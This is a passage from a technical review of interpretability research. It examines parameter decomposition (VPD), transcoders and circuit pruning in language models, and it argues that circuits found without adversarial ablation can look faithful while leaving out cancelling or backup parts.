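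The contrast is partly due to how each method was trained. VPD masks a random selection of matrices at every training step, so its training covers situations like all three protocols, while each transcoder's training covers only one. A fairer comparison would use transcoders trained on a random mixture of the protocols. The transcoders trained on single layers also look better on closer inspection, because replacing four layers degrades performance four to five times as much as replacing one, which is about what one would expect if the errors added up.

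VPD's own figures are harder to interpret. If its errors added across layers, masking one layer should produce about a quarter of the error from masking four, but the reported figures are between 0.32 and 0.42 for every protocol. They are also higher than the rise of 0.23 in the earlier table, where the ablation covered all 24 matrices, including those of the MLPs. The two evaluations must differ in more than the choice of matrices, so the large penalties for mismatched transcoders are better evidence than the exact level of VPD's scores.

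### Agreement between runs

If a network has a single correct decomposition, a good method should find it from any random seed. The similarities mentioned earlier, 0.48 for VPD and 0.81 for single-layer transcoders, come from a longer comparison in which Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with five seeds.

| What was compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
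| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| VPD before training, write directions | 0.13 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.35 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on layer output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on layer output | 0.61 |

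The agreement is well above chance, but a similarity of 0.28 corresponds to an angle of 74 degrees, so a typical subcomponent has no close copy in another run. Whole subcomponents score lower than their directions because a subcomponent's similarity is the product of the similarities of its two directions.

The training signal seems to matter more than the type of decomposition. Transcoders lose almost half their agreement when they are trained on the final output, which leaves them free to arrange the intermediate steps in different ways. VPD has some of the same freedom. The researchers are unsure how much weight to give these results and suggest that a network may have a space of equally faithful decompositions. The earlier pair of backup components is a small example, since one run could mark A as important and another could mark B.

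A robustness score therefore applies to one run, not to the network. The attack table covers a single decomposition. Repeating the attacks for the other seeds would show whether different sets of parts are equally robust, and whether they all collapse after the same number of steps.

### Larger models

Later work has studied larger models, but mostly with other methods and measures. VPD did poorly in Cao and colleagues' intruder test, which they also ran on VPD's decomposition of a single matrix in GPT-2 small. There, the odd text was identified 37 per cent of the time, above chance but well below the 68 per cent for their own method.

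They also tested edits by choosing a feature in the output of a matrix, deleting the components with the strongest estimated effect on it, and measuring how much of the resulting change fell on that feature. They compared this with deleting the same number of random components. For edits aimed at one feature, VPD's components were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 times as precise as random ones in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Components from their own method were 3.1, 2.7 and 6.7 times as precise as random ones.

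This is a poor result for a method meant to make parts safe to remove, but it does not directly contradict the any-combination condition. The test measures changes at the output of the edited matrix, whereas VPD is designed to preserve only the output of the whole model and may disturb activations that later layers ignore. Tuning may also have contributed, since Cao and colleagues kept VPD's original learning rates and used the same loss weights for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues advise adjusting these for each new model. Adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically did not change the overall result.

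The same experiments give mixed evidence on ablation training. In a variant of VPD with an extra loss on the matrix's own output, dropping the random and adversarial losses made single-feature edits less precise in all three models, with the ratio falling from 0.3 to 0.1, from 0.7 to 0.4 and from 1.1 to 0.4. The intruder score fell from 43 to 28 per cent in GPT-2 small but rose slightly in the two larger models. Ablation training seems to make edits more precise, but they are still not good.

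Cao and colleagues used their own method to split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, about 2,300 of which are active per token. *Sparse Weight Decomposition* rewrites each matrix as a product of two sparse ones, and covers 48 matrices of the same model and single matrices from Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. In an adversarial test of Cao and colleagues' components, the adversary would also need control of the leftover terms, because training does not force the components to add up to the original weights. These leftover terms could be much larger than VPD's.

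## Testing a circuit pruned for a single prediction

Robustness scores for a whole decomposition average over tens of thousands of tokens, but researchers often want to know which parts of the model produce one word on one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for these circuits for a few predictions, with and without an adversary. The circuits they found without one were much smaller and easier to read, but they left out most of what the model relies on.

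### Searching for the parts behind one word

On the prompt "The princess lost her crown.", the 67-million-parameter model predicts "her" after "lost" with a probability of 0.586. Only the first three tokens can influence this prediction. If each token has the average of 205 live subcomponents, the circuit has about 600 candidates, counting a subcomponent once for every token at which it is live. Many of them probably serve other purposes, such as predicting what follows "princess".

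To find the ones that matter for "her", the researchers keep the subcomponents frozen and optimise new causal importances for this prompt alone:

1. Run the trained importance predictor and note which subcomponents are live at each token.
2. Give each of these an adjustable importance, starting from the predictor's value. Fix all other importances at 0.
3. Run the model with random masks, and again with masks from a four-step attack that can target only the live subcomponents. Record the probability of "her" after "lost" in both runs.
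4. Adjust the importances so that these probabilities rise and the importances themselves shrink.
5. Go back to step 3. After 2,000 rounds, the subcomponents with an importance above 0 form the circuit.

The loss that step 4 reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac12 \ln p_{\text{random}}(\text{her}) \;-\; \tfrac12 \ln p_{\text{attacked}}(\text{her}) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t,c}\tilde g_{t,c}^{\;0.3},$$

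where $\tilde g_{t,c}$ is the new importance of subcomponent $c$ at token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping a part. Because of the exponent, an importance of 0.1 already costs half as much as an importance of 1, which pushes weak parts towards 0.

This search may not need an adversary. A decomposition in training can pass a weaker test by inventing parts, as the lookup table did, but this search can only choose among fixed parts. The researchers therefore also pruned with weaker tests. One used the importances themselves as masks, which is roughly the same as ablating all the parts outside the circuit together. Another used random masks instead of adversarial ones.

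| Pruned with | Parts kept | "her", importances as masks | "her", random masks | "her", under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances as masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random masks | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Random masks and attack | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit looks excellent but fails badly under adversarial ablation. Testing with random masks doesn't reveal this failure, and pruning with them produces a circuit that fails just as badly. Choosing among 600 fixed candidates evidently leaves plenty of room to find a circuit that looks good but fails the attack.

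The gap between 6 and 150 exaggerates the adversary's effect, however, because the penalty $\lambda$ was 1.0 for the small circuit and 0.09 for the large one. With six tokens, adding a seventh part at full importance to the small circuit would have added about 0.17 to its loss. Better prediction could have lowered the loss by at most $-\ln 0.895 = 0.11$, so any such part would have raised the total. The angle-bracket example below is a fairer comparison, since the penalties there differ only by a factor of two.

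### Two short pathways

The six parts form two chains. In the first, two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess". A value subcomponent in the fourth layer's attention then picks up their signal, and an output subcomponent writes it at "lost". This chain seems to carry the information that the person is female. The other chain consists of two subcomponents in the third layer's MLP, which respond to "lost" as a verb and make a following pronoun more likely.

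Evidence from outside the six-part circuit supports both descriptions. The researchers used gradients to estimate each link in the 150-part circuit, and the parts with the strongest links to "her" were again in the chains. Removing the last part of the first chain from the intact model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The verb detector depends on context as well as spelling. In "I'd like to do something like this", its importance is 1 on "do" and the first "like", and 0 on the second "like". One first-layer part responds to female names, but also to various unrelated text, some of it scientific.

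The small circuit omits the mechanism that directs the model's attention. Query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens attention reads from, and none of the circuit's six parts belongs to either. With those matrices removed, attention should spread evenly over the three tokens. The circuit still works because the only value subcomponent it keeps is at "princess", so attention can pass on information only from that token. The intact model, which isn't restricted in this way, uses query and key subcomponents that direct attention to the previous token on almost any text. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes the same shortcut in a circuit found with a different pruning method.

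The researchers also ran the six parts on "The lady lost her crown." On their own, the parts again gave "her" a probability of 0.895, so they capture something more general than one prompt. With random masks on everything else, the probability was 0.275, compared with 0.969 for the princess prompt. So after changing one word, the researchers could see that other parts matter without using an adversary.

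The six parts are sufficient in the usual sense. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls a circuit sufficient if it performs the task when the rest of the model is ablated, and necessary if the rest of the model cannot perform the task without it. A circuit could pass both tests and still describe the computation poorly, because neither test removes only some of the excluded parts.

### What the other 144 parts contribute

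Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the six parts fail under attack because they don't suppress pathways that lead to other words. They did not try to work out what each of the 150 parts does, but simple arithmetic shows how suppression could produce the pattern in the table.

Suppose that contributions to the log-odds of "her" are additive. The six core parts contribute 2.15, other supporting parts (including any that suppress rival words) contribute 8.20, and parts that favour rival words contribute −10. These numbers are invented to fit the measurements. Suppose also that the 150-part circuit keeps the core parts and 7.62 of the 8.20 in support, but none of the parts that favour rival words.

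| Run | Log-odds of "her" | Probability | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.15 + 8.20 − 10 = 0.35 | 0.587 | 0.586 |
| 6 parts alone | 2.15 | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| 6 parts, attacked | 2.15 − 10 = −7.85 | 0.0004 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts alone | 2.15 + 7.62 = 9.77 | 0.9999 | 1.000 |
| 150 parts, attacked | 9.77 − 10 = −0.23 | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Removing everything outside the six parts also removes the parts that push towards other predictions, so a small push towards "her" is enough. Adversarial ablation leaves those opposing parts in place and removes the parts outside the circuit that support "her". To pass this test, a circuit needs enough support for "her" to offset all the opposing parts at once, which would explain why it has to be so much larger.

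The additive account has four adjustable numbers, so its good fit to five measurements is weak evidence for it. It also gets one result wrong. Random masks keep about half of the support and half of the rivals, so the account predicts that the six-part circuit will score 0.78 under them, between the intact model and the six parts alone. The circuit scored 0.969, higher than both, so the real parts must interact in ways that addition doesn't capture.

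### When a circuit outscores its own model

The six parts give "her" a probability of 0.895, while the whole model gives it 0.586. If the excluded parts were unused, removing them would have left the probability at 0.586. The rise shows that they are used, just as a fall would. A rise is easier to mistake for success, because it can look as if the circuit has isolated the mechanism and the rest of the model only interferes.

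This warning also applies to the 150-part circuit, which gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when it runs alone. If all words other than "her" are grouped together, the KL divergence from the intact model is about 0.3 nats for the six parts alone and at least 2.4 nats for the 150 parts alone. Under attack, the 150-part circuit's divergence is only about 0.04 nats.

The overshoot occurs because the loss rewards a high probability for "her" and has no penalty for exceeding the model's own probability. Keeping a part that lowers the probability of "her" incurs a penalty and also worsens the score, so pruning removes it, however much the model uses it. The 150-part circuit therefore satisfies only a one-sided version of the any-combination condition, in which removing the other parts should not make "her" much less likely. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative loss that uses the KL divergence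 from the model's full output at that position. It would penalise changes in both directions, and pruning with it would probably keep more parts, but they did not use it in these examples.

The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, where half of the researchers work, overstates the result by calling the large circuit the subnetwork "required to predict *her* instead of *his*". The search never compared "her" with "his", and the summary omits that the probability falls to 0.443 under attack.

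Outscoring is common in research on circuits made of attention heads and the connections between them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find such circuits, score a circuit $C$ of a model $N$ by

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the right answer is preferred to a wrong one, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. Researchers had used such scores both to find parts that help with a task and to find all parts that affect it, so the benchmark has two measures. One averages $f$ over circuits of different sizes, and higher is better. The other averages the distance between $f$ and 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues recommend the distance for explaining a model's full algorithm.

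Very different circuits can score well on the two measures. In a competition based on the benchmark, one method's circuits for Gemma-2-2B had an average $f$ of 3.20 on a task like the sentence about Mary and John (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). On average, they preferred the right name more than three times as strongly as the model did. The same method achieved a distance of 0.04 on the same model and task. It must have used different circuits for this, because an average $f$ of 3.20 implies an average distance of at least 2.20.

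The difference probably lies in how the connections were selected. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that choosing the connections with the highest positive scores gives a better-performing circuit but discards important connections that lower performance. The one-sided loss has the same effect on the princess circuit. Outscoring is therefore a useful warning sign that can be detected without an adversary, but its absence doesn't show that the excluded parts are unused, since their effects can cancel out and leave the score exactly right.

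### The prince

The model gives "his" a probability of 0.512 in "The prince lost his crown." Pruning with the adversary kept 160 parts, which scored 1.000 alone, 0.998 under random masks and 0.383 under attack. Of the 150 parts in the princess circuit, 95 also appear in the prince circuit at the same token, so nearly two thirds of the princess circuit is not specific to "her". The shared parts include those that respond to the verb but not those that represent female gender.

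Pruning without the adversary again left six parts in two chains, and these parts again failed under attack. The chain that starts at "prince" is less specific than its counterpart, since its parts respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the model may predict male pronouns unless something marks the person as female.

As further support, they ran the princess prompt through the prince's six parts, and the prediction was "his". This is weak evidence, because the search had selected those parts for producing "his" and had left out the parts that carry femaleness. The earlier test is better evidence, because removing one part of the female chain from the intact model changed its prediction to "his", although the princess was still in the prompt.

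### An outside check on closing brackets

Most of the results so far compare one kind of masked run with another. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) recommends checking insights from a circuit on the full model wherever possible, and the third example includes several such checks. On the prompt "< u , v >", the model predicts the closing bracket after "v" with probability 0.547. Pruning with the adversary kept 158 parts. Pruning without it kept 14, and the resulting circuit failed completely under attack.

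Five of the 158 parts are attention outputs in the second layer, at the token "v". They help to bring forward the information that an angle bracket is open. The researchers removed them in three settings:

| Setting | Probability of ">" without the five parts |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.015 |
| 158-part circuit, under attack | 0.021 |
| 158-part circuit, importances as masks | about 1.000 |

These parts are necessary to the model. The attacked circuit also shows this, but in the ordinary test they appear irrelevant. Anyone who relied on the ordinary test would have removed a necessary step.

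Part of the explanation may be that probabilities cannot exceed 1. Removing the five parts lowers the intact model's log-odds by about 4.4. If the circuit alone starts at log-odds of 13 because the rivals are missing, the same loss leaves 8.6, which is still a probability of 0.9998. The ordinary test might therefore detect the effect if researchers reported log-odds. The circuit outscoring the intact model is a practical problem here because it hides the effects of further removals.

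The close match between 0.015 and 0.021 is also not conclusive. The attack has already removed most of the spare support, so removing almost anything else might make the circuit collapse. A control would be to remove parts that the model hardly needs, such as all but one of the fourth layer's attention outputs. Removing these lowers the intact model's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. If the attacked circuit also barely changed, that would show that it is more sensitive to losing important parts than unimportant ones. Bushnaq and colleagues do not report this test.

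The 14-part circuit still contains important parts. Its two strongest contributors to the closing bracket are MLP subcomponents in the third and fourth layers, as they are in the 158-part circuit. Removing the fourth-layer subcomponent from the intact model lowers the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158. Removing the third-layer one lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability moves to other closing marks, such as ")". The model evidently still predicts that something should close but can no longer determine that it should be an angle bracket.

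A small circuit therefore helps identify which parts to examine first in the intact model, but it is a poor guide to how those parts work together. In the larger circuit, the third layer appears to search for an opening bracket partly because the second layer has already passed on a signal that one may be open. The main pathway in the 14-part circuit runs through the third layer's attention but lacks that earlier step.

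### How far to trust the larger circuits

Even the circuits pruned with an adversary lose probability under attack. The princess circuit's probability falls from 0.586 to 0.443, which raises its prediction loss by 0.28 nats, and the prince circuit's falls from 0.512 to 0.383, which raises its loss by 0.29 nats. The loss of the six-part princess circuit rises by more than 7 nats. The circuits pruned with an adversary are larger and far more robust, but they must still be missing parts that matter.

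The real gap is probably wider, since the attacks had only four steps. At a learning rate of 1, each step can move a mask a long way, so the search is coarse. The researchers also used the same attack for pruning and testing, which favours circuits that resist this attack in particular. A longer search, or several searches from different random starts, could only lower the worst score found. For the whole decomposition, the damage grew almost fiftyfold when the attack was lengthened from 20 to 320 steps.

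The circuit may also include parts that the model doesn't ordinarily use. With only one prompt, the adversary can fit its masks to noise among the live subcomponents, and some of the 150 parts may be there only to offset that noise. Bushnaq and colleagues reason that all 150 probably play some role, because the search would otherwise have pruned them, but a part can help withstand an attack without contributing to the model's ordinary computation.

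The evidence also comes from very few predictions. Besides the three above, the researchers pruned a circuit for the bracket prompt after "u", where the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.119, and kept 162 parts. Pruning on many sentences of the same form, such as ones about queens losing rings and actresses losing keys, would give a broader test. The adversary could then use one mask for all the sentences, which would limit its use of noise and make a longer attack more informative.

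## Applying the test to circuits found by other methods

Bushnaq and colleagues pruned circuits for only a handful of predictions in one small model, but they believe the same fault affects any search that masks most of a network without an adversary and calls the remainder a circuit. They think such searches account for "a large fraction" of published work on finding circuits. They did not attack anyone else's circuits, so their conclusion rests on a general argument about large networks and on the assumption that other searches resemble theirs.

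### How an optimiser can find a false circuit

Suppose six nodes (model parts such as neurons or attention heads) add 5, 4, 2, −1, −3 and −6 to a model's output, for a total of 1. Keeping only the nodes that add 4 and −3 also gives 1, because the other four cancel out. So does keeping only those that add 2 and −1. These two circuits share no nodes, yet each matches the model's output exactly. By choosing which nodes to keep, the optimiser can also produce any other whole number from −10 to 11.

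Adversarial ablation easily reveals the problem with the first circuit. If the adversary removes −1 and −6 but keeps 5 and 2, the output rises from 1 to 8.

A search through a large network will find coincidences that may seem unlikely, like the cancelling pair described earlier, because there are so many combinations to choose from. The princess example had roughly 600 candidate parts, and there are about 63 trillion ways to keep 6 of them. If only one in a million of those circuits happened to favour "her", the search would still have 63 million to choose from.

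The argument weakens when one circuit has to work on many inputs. Suppose a random six-part circuit has a one in ten chance of being right on any given prompt, independently of the other prompts. About six of the 63 trillion would be right on 13 prompts by luck, but probably none would be right on 20. Real searches leave more room for lucky circuits than this, because prompts that share a template are far from independent and larger circuits offer far more combinations. Still, Bushnaq and colleagues pruned for one prompt at a time, where the problem is likely to be worst, and they acknowledge that most other searches use a whole set of prompts.

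### Networks trained to have small circuits

The best test case so far is a kind of network designed to have small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it easier to trace what it does.

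The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15. They gave every node an on-off mask that applied to all prompts and tokens, and trained the masks to reduce both the loss and the number of nodes kept. They mean-ablated the excluded nodes, setting each to its average activation over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary ones, with few zero weights) that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

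This search has a lot of freedom. The researchers tuned its settings over 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. Pruning often left the model's final scores badly calibrated, so they also rescaled and shifted those scores. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits are both sufficient and necessary, but neither check can rule out that the excluded nodes have large effects that cancel each other out.

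The researchers' better evidence comes from predictions about the intact model. One circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the signal, and a stray open bracket in an earlier comment should inflate it. Both changes caused the full model to make errors, and the researchers report that the attack also works on dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the model uses the averaging step, but it doesn't show that the excluded nodes are unused.

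The researchers concede that their circuits fail a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. It requires, among other things, that an irrelevant node can take any value it has on other text without affecting the result. In early experiments, this requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a network into unusual states should hurt its performance much more often than help, so the test should rarely make a circuit look better than it is. That is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but an optimiser that chooses among an enormous number of circuits will pick out the rare ones that the ablation helps.

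### Evidence that pruning can mislead

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the work on a smaller scale. He trained one dense and three weight-sparse transformers, each with two layers, on simple stories. On two of his three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not describe the models accurately.

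The first test used a nonsense task. Normally the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. Drori pruned the model to find circuits that predict "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The circuit probably reuses the model's real distinction between male and female names, and pruning supplies the false connection to "is" and "when".

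Restoring all the excluded nodes is enough to reject this circuit, without an adversary. This recovers the intact model, which presumably does not make these absurd predictions. The any-combination condition includes this case, but a search that scores only the pruned model does not test it.

The circuits for the real tasks had subtler faults. One pronoun circuit used the shortcut described earlier and spread its attention evenly over all the words, while the original model attended strongly to the name.

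Pruning also changed what some nodes do. Drori's second task was to choose "him" or "her" after a phrase such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged". One node in a circuit for this task responds negatively to female names in the pruned model, but positively to male names in the original. Another node's activation at the end of the phrase indicates the gender of the first of the two names in the pruned model, but doesn't depend on that name in the original. A researcher who inferred these nodes' roles from the pruned model would be wrong about the original.

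Drori then tested whether the circuits generalise as the model does. The two names in his pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. He ran the search 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. The original model was right on 89 per cent of prompts with opposite genders and 81 per cent of prompts with the same gender, so it cannot have been relying on the second rule. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, which suggests that they used the second rule.

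### Small signals made large

Part of the trouble comes from layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's activations to a standard overall size. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the activations, so the last normalisation enlarges whatever remains. Suppose the original model's final activation has size 10 and includes a signal of 2 units favouring the right word. Rescaling the activation to size 1 reduces the signal to 0.2. A circuit might keep only a tenth of the original signal, 0.2 units, in an activation of size 0.5. Rescaling that activation to size 1 raises the signal to 0.4, twice the original model's.

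To block this shortcut, Drori froze the scaling factors at their values in the intact model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On prompts with two names of the same gender, these circuits generalised better in a model of width 3,072 but worse in a model of width 1,024. Drori had tuned the search separately for each model, so the difference may be due to luck in the choice of settings. Normalisation seems to explain why some circuits are so small, but freezing it does not reliably make them faithful.

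Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that his results are only weak evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. He also did not directly test the circuits that Gao and colleagues found. He replaced excluded nodes with zero because this gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but he later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the circuit for the simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. In a reply, someone who appears to be a member of the original team wrote that mean ablation had usually given the smaller circuits in their experiments.

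Someone working on parameter decomposition also replied, reporting similar problems and setting out the general argument about cancellation. They recommended letting an adversary with a shared mask choose which excluded nodes to ablate. This would also deal with normalisation, because many excluded nodes would stay in place and the activations would shrink less. Neither Drori nor Gao and colleagues report such an attack.

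A third exchange concerned earlier studies in which masking alone made networks with random weights perform well on image tasks. A commenter objected that anyone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will find a usable screw, and that this doesn't make the shape of a real screw uninformative. That is fair, but it means that a circuit's shape is weak evidence unless one also knows how many alternatives the search covered.

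Later work avoids the pruning problem by studying single weights across all kinds of text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) covers a model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and the dense model Pythia-70m. According to the summary in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an automated method found explanations for 17 to 35 per cent of the nonzero weights in sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent in dense ones. The method used held-out text to check each explanation of when a weight matters. The results independently support weight-sparse training, but a weight that seems not to matter by itself may still be a backup for another.

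### Two earlier worst-case tests

Researchers had looked for the worst case well before parameter decomposition was introduced. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads and measured performance by the log-odds of the right name against the wrong one. The full model averaged 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that.

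They doubted that this was enough, because the model has spare parts. When they removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, other heads took over and the score fell by only 5 per cent. They therefore added a criterion called completeness. If $F$ is the average score, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, then

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. In other words, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should leave both with similar scores.

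With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so the researchers tried three ways of choosing them. Random sets and whole groups of heads with the same function gave only small gaps. The third method, a greedy search, repeatedly drew ten random heads from the circuit and removed the one that changed the score most. It found a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. As printed, the procedure ranks heads by their effect on the circuit alone, so a search aimed directly at the gap might find a larger one.

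The greedy search was less useful for comparing circuits. A cruder circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did. Random and group removals showed that the cruder circuit was less complete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

The completeness test removes parts of the circuit and treats everything outside it as a block, either all present or all absent, whereas adversarial ablation keeps the circuit and varies the parts outside. The two tests can disagree. Suppose the circuit includes A but not B, the two backups from earlier. It passes adversarial ablation, because the output stays at 10 as long as A is present. It fails the completeness test, because without A the model still outputs 10, thanks to B, while the circuit outputs 7. The tests can also disagree when a cancelling pair lies outside the circuit.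 The completeness test misses the pair because it keeps or removes both parts together, while adversarial ablation removes just one, which changes the output.

Another approach is to look for the inputs on which a circuit does worst. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* that a good average can hide failures on a small share of inputs. They tested two circuits besides the one from Wang and colleagues. One completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year, and the other names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. For each task, they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 alternative inputs, which supplied the replacement activations for everything outside the circuit, and measured the KL divergence from the full model in nats.

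| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Function parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Right name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Even the averages are high, partly because this test is stricter than the original ones. Wang and colleagues compared only two names, while the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. The alternative inputs could also differ in more ways, such as the place and object in the name task as well as the people.

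The worst cases were more informative than the averages. The name circuit often failed when the object was a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that heads outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. In the parameter task, seven of the ten worst cases used the same alternative input, which contained a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict that word. By contrast, the year circuit's most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

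This search tries many inputs but always replaces everything outside the circuit. It can reveal that an excluded part matters in some contexts. But if the effects of two excluded parts cancel on every input, the search will probably miss them, because their replacements both come from the same alternative input, so they cancel too.

One advantage of sampling over a gradient search is that it supports statistical guarantees. For instance, 1,282 independent samples are enough to put an upper limit on the 95th percentile with 95 per cent confidence. However, no finite sample gives such a limit for the maximum.

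### What learned masks do and don't test

Many newer methods learn which parts to exclude, so they are the most obvious targets of the criticism. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* puts masks on the connections between attention heads and MLPs. During training, each mask blends a connection's activation on the current sentence with its activation on an altered one. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1, replaces all the excluded connections, and measures the resulting circuit's KL divergence from the full model. In CodeLlama-13B, it found circuits that matched the model's performance on a logic task with about 1,550 of the 3.88 million connections (0.04 per cent).

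Several features of this method make false circuits less likely than in the princess example. The loss compares the circuit with the model's full output, so it doesn't reward a circuit for outscoring the model. The researchers also tested the circuits on new sentences. For one version of the name task, they used 200 training examples and more than 36,000 test examples. In two small transformers compiled from known programs, the method recovered the correct circuits exactly.

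But none of these checks restores some of the excluded connections while leaving others out. Although the masks fluctuate during training, a connection that the search has firmly rejected almost always has a mask of 0. The final test then replaces all the rejected connections together, so rejected connections that cancel one another out on most of the sentences would pass.

Optimal ablation is nearly the opposite of adversarial ablation, since it uses the least harmful constant. Li and Janson report that it gives smaller circuits with lower loss than other kinds of ablation. A good score shows that the circuit can work without the information that the excluded parts carry about a particular input, but not that those parts have no effect in the intact model, where their activations vary and may differ greatly from the chosen constants. Constants learned together can also compensate for one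 another.

The training procedure does include partial ablations. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses this procedure to simplify transformers before translating them into readable programs. To decide whether to keep a connection, the procedure mixes the original activation with the learned constant in a random proportion. This resembles SPD's random masks and is a broader test than replacing everything at once, but random masks were not enough for the princess prompt.

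Bushnaq and colleagues think it "very unlikely" that circuits from learned masks would withstand adversarial ablation. The cancellation argument and Drori's results make this plausible, but the princess example becomes less informative as the range of inputs widens and the circuit matches the model's full output more closely. Their claim should be easy to test. Edge masks are already continuous, so a researcher could hold the circuit fixed and run gradient ascent on the masks of the excluded edges, using the same masks for every test sentence.

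### Proving that a circuit is robust

A proof would settle the question for the cases it covers, unlike an attack that finds nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) adapts tools for proving that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer.

One of their guarantees concerns the activations that replace the excluded parts. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output on an input $x$, and let $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ be the circuit's output when the excluded parts have the activations $\alpha$. The researchers choose a continuous range of inputs $Z$, such as all images within a certain distance of a given one. The circuit is robust if

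$$\lVert f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f(x)\rVert \le \delta$$

for every $\alpha$ that the excluded parts can take on an input in $Z$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error. To prove this, the method joins two copies of the network. One copy processes an input from $Z$ and passes the activations of the excluded parts to the other, which runs the circuit on $x$. A program called a verifier then calculates limits on the difference in output across the whole range. These limits may be looser than necessary, so a failed proof doesn't always mean that the circuit is faulty.

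A second guarantee covers every input in a continuous range, with the replacement activations held fixed. Hadad and colleagues obtained circuits with such guarantees, while even extremely small changes broke circuits found by checking sampled inputs. Their experiments used image models that are standard in verification research, so they do not show that the method works for language models.

The guarantee for replacement activations is also weaker in one respect than the any-combination condition, because all the excluded parts take their activations from the same alternative input. The proof therefore doesn't cover removing one excluded part while keeping another. In the six-node example, the effects of the four excluded nodes might cancel out on every input in the range. The circuit would then pass, although an adversary could break it by removing only two of those nodes.

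Cancellation can also leave useless parts inside a circuit. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy circuit with three nodes in which removing any single node gives wrong answers, but removing a particular pair leaves the output correct because the two nodes cancel. A search that removes one node at a time would stop without removing that pair. Guaranteeing only that no single part can be removed is weaker, but it can still take a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of parts. For the 38,912 subcomponents that VPD started with, the square is about 1.5 billion, and each check may require a proof that takes a lot of computation.

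A verifier could in principle cover adversarial ablation by treating the masks as inputs, since each mask ranges from its causal importance to 1. But masks in later layers multiply activations that already depend on masks in earlier layers. These products are hard to bound tightly, and the bounds would tend to get looser with each layer.

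## How much robustness to require

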